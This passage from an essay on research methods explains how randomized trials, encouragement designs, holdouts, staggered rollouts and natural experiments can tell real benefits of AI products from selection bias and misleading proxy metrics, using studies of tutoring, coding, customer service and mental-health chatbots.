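A trial will understate the benefit of AI if some of the control group secretly use it. Suppose AI cuts working time by 20%, and 90% of the AI group use it but so do 40% of the control group. The groups will differ by only (0.9 − 0.4) × 20 = 10 percentage points. Dividing this by the difference in use, 0.5, recovers the full 20, but only if the researchers know how many people in the control group used AI, and those who were told not to use it may not admit that they did.

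In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 673 German IT apprentices a ChatGPT Pro account, while the control group had no internet access. The apprentices with ChatGPT scored 26 to 44 percentage points higher across three tasks, roughly double the control group's scores. Even on two tasks that went beyond their training, the gain was 26 to 31 points. Apprentices take their exams without the internet, so this comparison is suitable for judging their formal skills. At work, however, people without AI can still look things up online, so the trial probably overstates the gain over ordinary work.

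*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) gave its control group limited AI because people so often break no-AI rules. In the trial, 54 computer science students built a small website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent did better on the website but understood their own code less well, and still preferred the agent. Because the control group had some AI help, the trial probably understates how much the agent improved the website compared with no AI.

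### Expectations, novelty and trials that end too soon

Participants may give the answers they think the researchers want to hear, which makes the benefit look too large. This was a worry in the Mindsurf trial. The benefit can also look too large if people in the control group are disappointed and put in less effort. It can look too small if participants distrust AI or think the researchers are looking for harm.

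Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring something participants don't report themselves. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly gave two thirds of 133 American patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant and made the rest wait until the study ended. According to *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), attorneys at an independent firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Blind grading prevents the graders' hopes for AI from influencing the scores, but the control group could still try less hard.

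Novelty makes a benefit look too large if people work harder with a new tool and then lose interest. The patent trial tested for this by measuring drafts twice. In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that AI raised draft quality by 0.34 SD after 10 days and 0.38 SD after 90, so the gain showed no sign of fading. But only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full study. The 90-day figure would be too high if lawyers who disliked the assistant were especially likely to leave, or too low if those who left were busy lawyers who got a lot out of it.

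Short trials can also understate the benefit if participants have had little practice with AI. Domenic, a Google engineer who took part in METR's first trial, writes that company policy had barred him from most of the leading AI coding tools at work, so he had practised with them only on weekend projects. Organisations take even longer to adapt. aleximas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that code reviews, meetings and coordination limit the gains from faster programming until firms reorganise the work.

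Harm to skills may also take time to appear, in which case a short trial would overstate AI's benefit. Brosch and colleagues found no loss of understanding when they questioned apprentices immediately after each task, but questions asked that soon can't measure how much apprentices would learn over a year of relying on ChatGPT. Some harm appears quickly if researchers look for it. The losses in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* emerged after about ten minutes with AI.

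### Effects on other people

A trial that records only a programmer's own time can overstate the benefit to her team, because writing code faster may create more work for the colleagues who check it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had grown several times faster than those gains. These data are observational, so other changes at the companies may be partly responsible. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a similar gap between the amount of code developers write, which rises a lot with AI, and the amount of new software they release.

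A trial can also hide a benefit that spreads to the control group, for example if programmers with AI build a tool that the control group also uses to work faster. Randomizing whole teams, as Baicker and Song did with whole worksites, would reduce this problem and also count the reviewers' time.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

A randomized trial can estimate the average effect of AI accurately and still mislead about particular tasks. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier (2026) randomly assigned 128 employees of an industrial company to work with or without generative AI. Those with AI were faster on all three types of task. Their work was better when they had to present existing knowledge or create something new, but worse when they had to find information. Averaging quality across the tasks would have hidden that loss.

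In the patent trial, AI improved drafts for both junior and senior lawyers. After 90 days, the lawyers reviewed a patent application without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using the assistant did 0.45 SD better than senior controls, while juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors had both more strong results and more weak ones. The assistant may have helped some juniors learn and led others to stop thinking for themselves.

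This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 juniors did the review, seven of them controls, according to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary. With groups this small, chance would typically move the difference between treated and control juniors by about 0.45 SD, as much as the seniors gained. The trial could therefore have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors', and seven people are far too few to estimate the normal spread of scores. Google also paid for the study, supplied the assistant and employs all of Autor's co-authors.

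### Are trials out of date by the time they report?

AI improves faster than researchers publish, so a trial's results may be outdated by the time they appear. The patent trial ran from May to October 2025, according to its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, but the paper came out in September 2026. Balepur and colleagues published in July 2026 but tested GPT-4.1, which was by then more than a year old. Better AI also makes some trials harder to run, because more developers will refuse to work without it as they gain more from it. A design like METR's may therefore understate the benefit most when the benefit is largest.

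A better model may not change every outcome. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had been using it, most of whom switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. The study compared changes in their work with changes among 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to the stronger model raised the share of proposed code changes that developers merged into their projects within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

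This is weak evidence that older findings still hold. Before Fable 5 came out, about 93% of its future users' changes were already being merged within a week, so the share could hardly rise. In a sample of changes from the study, authors had merged 95% themselves, which makes merging a poor test of quality. The stronger model might have saved a lot of time or made harder projects possible without affecting this measure. The study also compares two recent models, which differ much less than models from early 2025 and late 2026 do.

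Estimates of how much AI speeds up a task will probably go out of date fastest, because they depend directly on the model and on people's skill with it. METR's estimates moved from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup for the returning developers in under a year, though the two intervals overlap slightly. Neither figure is a sound basis for predicting how a model released in late 2026 will affect speed.

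People's inability to judge their own speedup is likely to last longer than the slowdown found in the first trial. METR (2025) explains that it considered leading with this misjudgement when it presented the trial, because the evidence for it was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The top of the confidence interval for the speedup was close to zero, but far below the speedup developers believed they had gained. METR also expected the misjudgement to occur in more settings than the slowdown. Judging the speedup may even get harder as fewer people remember working without AI.

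## Which evaluation designs separate real gains from selection and proxy improvement?

Correcting selection bias doesn't fix a misleading proxy, or vice versa. A sound evaluation therefore needs random or nearly random assignment of the product to users, and an outcome that the product can't raise without helping them.

### Random offers

Randomly choosing who is offered an AI system allows the simplest fair comparison. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe a large trial of this kind at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 customer service agents had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution for each customer's problem, while 3,045 worked without it. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and 17.9% of those with access never used one.

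Offering agents access to suggestions raised customers' average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Going from using suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat raised it by an estimated 0.184 points. The ratio of these effects implies that the offer raised use by about 23 percentage points (0.042 ÷ 0.184 = 0.23).

The larger figure relies on access alone having no effect, and Ni and colleagues found no significant effects among agents who had the assistant but never used it. But the figure is a poor forecast of what compulsory use would achieve, because agents presumably used the suggestions they thought were good. If they had to use one in every chat, they would have to send the bad ones too.

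### Random encouragement

When everybody can already use a product, researchers can randomly encourage some people to use it more, for example with reminders, training or a discount. If the encouraged group does better, and the encouragement affected outcomes only by increasing use, the extra use must be responsible. Researchers can then calculate the effect of use as they would for a random offer.

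In a trial of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools, children used the tutor far less than planned. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned children to use it alone or with a helper, either an after-school staff member or a middle school student who read well. The goal was two 30-minute sessions a week. Children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. A summary in *One Click Away* reports that the helpers raised use but not achievement.

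Even if reading scores had risen, some of the gain might have come from the helpers teaching reading themselves rather than from the software. A text-message reminder would be a better form of encouragement, because it is unlikely to teach a child to read.

### How many people does a trial need?

Low take-up is a serious problem because halving the effect of an offer quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

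people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting an effect of size d.

Suppose an AI tutor raises the marks of students who use it by 0.10 SD. If everyone offered the tutor uses it, a trial needs 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 students per group, to detect the effect. If only half use it, the effect of the offer falls to 0.05 SD.

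| Difference in use between the groups | Effect of the offer | Students per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
| 50 percentage points | 0.05 SD | 6,280 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.01 SD | 157,000 |

The last row could describe a trial of a reminder that raises use from 40% to 50%. A trial that size is too large for most universities to run, but a company with a billion users could easily run it, provided it can measure the outcome.

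Researchers can reduce these numbers by testing students beforehand. If earlier marks have a correlation of 0.7 with final marks, adjusting for them cuts the required sample by about half, to roughly 800 per group in the first row. Attrition raises the number of students needed at the start. A trial that loses a fifth of its students has to start with about 1,960 to finish with 1,570. Recruiting more students won't correct any bias that arises if the students who leave differ between the groups.

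Several of the trials described earlier were far smaller than this. The trial of the AI friend Sam had about 100 students per group, for which the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.40 SD.

### Keeping a feature from some users

When companies launch a feature, they can easily run a randomized test by withholding it for a while from a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout. The Washington Post did this in October and November 2024, before the public launch of a search tool that answers readers' questions with AI. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 readers, of whom 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual search results and 26,639 saw only the usual results.

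Even here, the way readers were assigned can affect the results. The Post varied the daily share of readers who got AI answers, over a period that included a presidential election. If that share was higher in election week, a simple comparison of the two groups would partly reflect differences between election-week readers and other readers. The researchers adjusted for the week of each reader's first search and got similar results. The Post also assigned browsers rather than people, so a reader with a phone and a laptop could have been in both groups.

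A five-week experiment may be too short to show long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said that company experiments typically last between three days and three months. Some longer experiments had different results. Facebook removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, from a random group's feed. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Flattery from a chatbot may likewise increase use at first and reduce it later, in which case a short test would favour it.

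A holdout measures what one feature adds to a product, so it can't show whether the whole product benefits anyone. Long holdouts are also awkward to run, because engineers have to maintain the old version and the company may be withholding something useful. If the new version keeps changing, the final comparison covers many updates, and it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

### Randomizing classes, schools or teams

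If colleagues share an AI tool, or a teacher builds lessons around it, researchers can't sensibly give it to one person and deny it to the next. They can randomize the whole group instead, as the wellness trial at BJ's did with worksites. The drawback is that people in the same group resemble each other, so each additional person provides less information. The required sample grows by a factor of:

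1 + (people per group − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between members of the same group. With classes of 25 and r = 0.1 the factor is 3.4, so the trial of 1,570 students per arm would need about 5,340 students per arm, or 214 classes.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used the Gemini chatbot in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.258 SD relative to the other classes, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488. A trial that randomized individual students could have produced an equally wide interval with only about 290 students.

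The same report gives an effect of use of 0.380 SD for the 69% of students who completed at least 12 hours. This is roughly 0.258 ÷ 0.69, which attributes the whole gain to those students, so it is too high if students who did 11 hours also learned something from Gemini. On its product page, Google Cloud uses this larger effect and tells customers that the gain was like moving a student from the 50th to the 64th percentile. A school deciding whether to adopt Gemini needs to know the effect of the offer, which corresponds to a move from the 50th to the 60th.

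*One Click Away* describes a Tennessee trial that randomized grades within schools. The implied effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14 SD, roughly twice the effect of the offer. Khan Academy's founder, Khan, calls 0.14 "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

Neither estimate isolates the AI's effect. Students in the program got Khan Academy's ordinary practice exercises together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, and practised about 30 minutes more a week on the platform. The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two thirds of the days they practised, and the gains were about what earlier research would predict from the exercises alone. The randomized trial fairly tested the whole package, but it would have needed a third group with the exercises and no Khanmigo to measure what the AI added.

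### Staggered rollouts

Companies often release a feature in one place before another, which lets analysts use difference-in-differences to compare how outcomes change in the two places. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Change.org, a petition website. In 2023 the site fully launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before it did so in Australia.

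This removes one important kind of selection, because petition writers did not choose when their country got the tool. The researchers could also include all petitions, whether or not the writer used AI. They estimated that AI wrote more than half of the petitions posted where the tool was available.

The comparison still assumes that petitions in the four countries would have followed parallel trends without the launch. Australia's national referendum that October, for example, could have changed what people petitioned about. Corpus and colleagues found parallel trends before the launch and got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India as comparison countries.

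A company could avoid most of this doubt by randomizing the order in which schools or clinics get its product. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the product, which makes it attractive when permanently withholding the product would be unfair. Once every site has it, no comparison group is left, so the trial can't measure effects that take longer to appear than the rollout lasts.

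### Bans, outages and price changes

Sometimes an outside event changes who can use AI for reasons unrelated to how those people are doing. For example, Italy's ban made ChatGPT unavailable there from March 31 to April 28, 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal, both when the ban began and when it ended. Using both dates helps because an unrelated Italian trend is unlikely to begin on the first and reverse on the second.

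In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. After Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced developers there briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. An observational study of ChatGPT users would have had trouble detecting the improvement among less experienced developers, because those who felt ChatGPT held them back could stop using it.

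The ban shows only what happened when people suddenly lost a 2023 chatbot for four weeks. Some Italians could also have reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and that would make the measured effect too small.

*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* treats ChatGPT's global outage of December 2024 as a natural experiment, but its evidence comes from Reddit discussions, and the people most upset by an outage are probably the most likely to post about it. An employer with good records could do better by comparing how many support requests its staff resolved during an outage with the number in the same hours on other days. But an outage lasting a few hours couldn't reveal much about learning or loneliness.

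Researchers often know what kind of event would give them better evidence. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), an observational study of the coding tool Claude Code, passes a placebo test that uses false adoption dates a year too early. But the test can't rule out that developers adopt the tool because they are starting a new project. The paper suggests three sources of better evidence: a free version that reaches some regions first, a change in price, or a cutoff for eligibility. For instance, if a university gave free access to students with at least 60 credits, those with 59 and 60 would be nearly alike except for their access. Comparing them would give a credible estimate of the tool's effect, though only for students near the cutoff.

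### Choosing an outcome that the product can't inflate

None of these designs protects against a bad measure. At Alibaba, the assistant raised ratings and shortened chats slightly, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the company had not changed its rules about what agents could offer, so agents could be quicker and more pleasant without being able to solve more problems. Customers value speed and courtesy, but a manager who saw only the ratings might have thought the assistant was solving more problems.

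Change.org provides a clearer example of a proxy failing. Before the AI tool arrived, longer petitions with more varied and complex vocabulary tended to do better. The tool made the median petition about 54 words (49%) longer and made vocabulary more varied and complex. Yet the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days did not improve. The estimated change was −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3). Perhaps long petitions had succeeded because their writers cared enough to write a lot, and the tool added length without making writers care more.

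Corpus and colleagues publicly registered the comment measure as their main outcome before the analysis. Registration prevents researchers from measuring many things and reporting whichever improved. If a product does nothing and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. But registration doesn't make an outcome worth measuring. A company could register thumbs-up clicks and follow its plan without measuring whether users benefited.

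Measuring outcomes outside the product helps separate real gains from proxy improvement. In Sierra Leone, Google paid another organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the mathematics tests. Oxford MeasurEd scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Sick leave records, exam results and the judgments of blind graders also come from outside the product. These measures can miss benefits that matter to users, such as enjoyment, so it makes sense to report user ratings alongside them.

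For learning, the test also has to take place without AI and preferably some time later. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the gain was still there a week later among students who had used AI as a tutor, but faded among those who had let it write for them. A single test at the end of the session would have missed the fading. (If students chose for themselves how to use the AI, though, the difference between these two kinds of user may partly reflect selection.)

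### Testing whether a quick metric predicts a lasting outcome

Waiting a year for every result is impractical, so companies look for early measures that predict later ones. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind this approach. One is surrogacy, meaning that once we know someone's score on the quick metric, knowing whether they had the product tells us nothing more about their later outcome. With S for the quick metric and Y for the later outcome:

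E[Y | S, D=1] = E[Y | S, D=0]

The invented practice scores from earlier violate this, because the same practice score went with a lower exam score for students who had AI.

The other assumption is comparability, meaning that the relationship found in past experiments still holds in the new one. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an example of how companies break this assumption. Suppose people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, but activity on day 60 might not change.

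The participants agreed that a company can't validate a quick metric without running at least some long experiments. Comparing early and late effects across those experiments can mislead. If one group contains keener people by chance, both its early and late results will be too high, so the two will seem related even when no product had any effect. One solution is to split each experiment randomly in half and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the chance errors are independent.

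Early test results are often good enough for business decisions. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have agreed with those made after two months in 95% of cases. Early estimates of an effect's size are less reliable. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could more than double between two months and one year. Estimates of these long-term effects from observational data were often wrong, sometimes about the direction, even with rich controls.

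These companies mostly wanted to predict revenue or how many people would keep using the product. An early metric that predicts whether a user returns six months later may not predict whether the user is better off. To check that a metric predicts benefit, a company would need long trials that measure outcomes such as unaided exam scores or depression.

### What the US regulator's advisers recommended

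The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. On November 6, 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed what evidence it would want for a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

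FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the members' view that waiting lists "may not be ideal controls" for such studies. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) says they supported "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls", but neither document records agreement on a replacement. At the meeting, committee member John Torous worried that many studies of digital mental health tools had used waiting lists or inactive controls. Caroline Pearson, whose institute had reviewed those studies, called the concern valid and said that the tools helped most when people were getting no other care. This is another reason to choose the comparator based on the care patients would otherwise get.

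The committee also wanted outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question test for depression. It suggested measuring how well people function and how often the device fails to detect danger. Members said the relationship between engagement and clinical results may not be well understood. Bradley Karlin, who works for a federal health research agency, said insurers worry about generative AI promoting engagement without clinical value. For devices sold without a prescription, the committee asked for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period.

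This advice covered medical devices, and the FDA does not have to follow it. The meeting did not cover general-purpose chatbots, which many people use for the same problems. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, argued at the meeting that existing rules were adequate for low-risk wellness products. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research responded to this general position by saying that wellness and treatment overlap, because users with mild problems can quickly reach a crisis.

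### Repeating short trials as products change

Zuckerman also warned that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) propose repeating short randomized trials in ordinary classrooms, so that each new version gets its own test. They tried this with Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, in English schools. For four weeks, students spent half an hour a week on either a Medly activity or revision with any other resources they liked. The Medly students scored 0.33 SD higher (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48).

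The trial was quick but had weaknesses. Of the 929 students who started, 30.7% did not take the final test, including 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the Medly group. An AI marked the tests. Class teachers then checked the marks and could change them, and they may well have known which students had used Medly. An earlier version of the evaluation reported larger gains among students who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions, but Harrison and colleagues do not treat those figures as causal because keen students answer more questions.

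They call the result provisional and want further trials to test it. Repetition would average out chance errors and show whether the gain holds with a different model. But later trials also have to fix the earlier ones' faults, because if every trial loses more control students than Medly students, or lets teachers adjust the marks, combining 20 of them will give a precise but biased answer.

### Cost, consent and control

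A company can randomize access at almost no cost, but measuring the right outcome is expensive. The company has to pay for independent tests, track people who have stopped using the product, and sometimes provide staff to keep participants safe. According to the FDA minutes, the Therabot trial team monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary. These costs are easier to justify for a product that claims to treat depression than for one that sorts emails.

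Withholding a product is hardest to defend when it probably works and people urgently need it. Delayed access often solves this problem, as when Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after its trial ended. When nobody knows whether a product helps, a trial may well be fairer than giving it to everyone. People should still know that they are taking part in a study of their mental health, even if companies routinely test small product changes without asking. Asking for consent can also create selection, since the families who return a consent form may not be typical. Google obtained consent from parents and students in Sierra Leone, while Harrison and colleagues relied on head teachers' consent for what they considered low-risk schoolwork.

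Companies have the data and control access to their products, so excluding them would rule out many of the best designs, but they also have an interest in the result. In the Tennessee trial, the school district could decide which grades used Khanmigo, so the study didn't depend on Khan Academy to control access. Khan Academy supplied data but, according to Khan, had no part in designing or running the study. Outsiders can rarely control who uses a consumer chatbot, except by paying people to stop using it.

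A reasonable compromise is for the company to randomize and share its data, while independent researchers choose and collect the outcomes and are free to publish whatever they find. Google's trial partly followed this design. It had a registered plan and outside testing, but Google analyzed the results itself. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics experiments, also lets readers check details such as how many students took the final test (1,637 of 1,763). When a company runs a series of trials, as Google is doing, registration also lets readers see if the results of one are never published.

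### Designs and the faults they remove

| Design | Selection bias | Misleading proxy | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random offer | Removed | Remains | Low take-up dilutes the effect |
| Random encouragement | Removed, if the encouragement has no other effect | Remains | Needs a very large sample |
| Feature holdout | Removed | Remains | Tests one feature, not the whole product |
| Randomized classes, schools or teams | Removed | Remains | Less precise for the same number of people |
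| Staggered rollout | Reduced, or removed if the order is random | Remains | Other local changes; no comparison after full release |
| Ban, outage or price change | Reduced | Remains | Short, and specific to one event |
| Outcome registered in advance | Remains | Reduced, by preventing selective reporting | The registered outcome may be a poor one |
| Measure taken outside the product | Remains | Reduced | Can miss benefits that users value |
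| Unaided test after use ends | Remains | Removed for claims about learning | Irrelevant if people will always have AI |
| Quick metric checked in long randomized trials | Removed within those trials | Reduced | May fail for a new kind of product |

A convincing study needs at least one design from the first six rows and one from the last four. Anyone who reads a claim that an AI system benefits its users can ask:

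- What did the comparison group have instead, and is that what people would really do without the product?
- Who or what decided which people used it?
- Is the figure the effect of the offer or the effect of use, and how many people took up the offer?
- Could the product raise this measure without helping anyone?
- Did the researchers name their main outcome before they saw the results?
- How many people were missing at the end, and were more missing from one group?
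- Was the trial large enough to detect a benefit of a realistic size?
- Did the gain last, and did anyone check what happened without the AI?
- Could the company have kept a bad result to itself?
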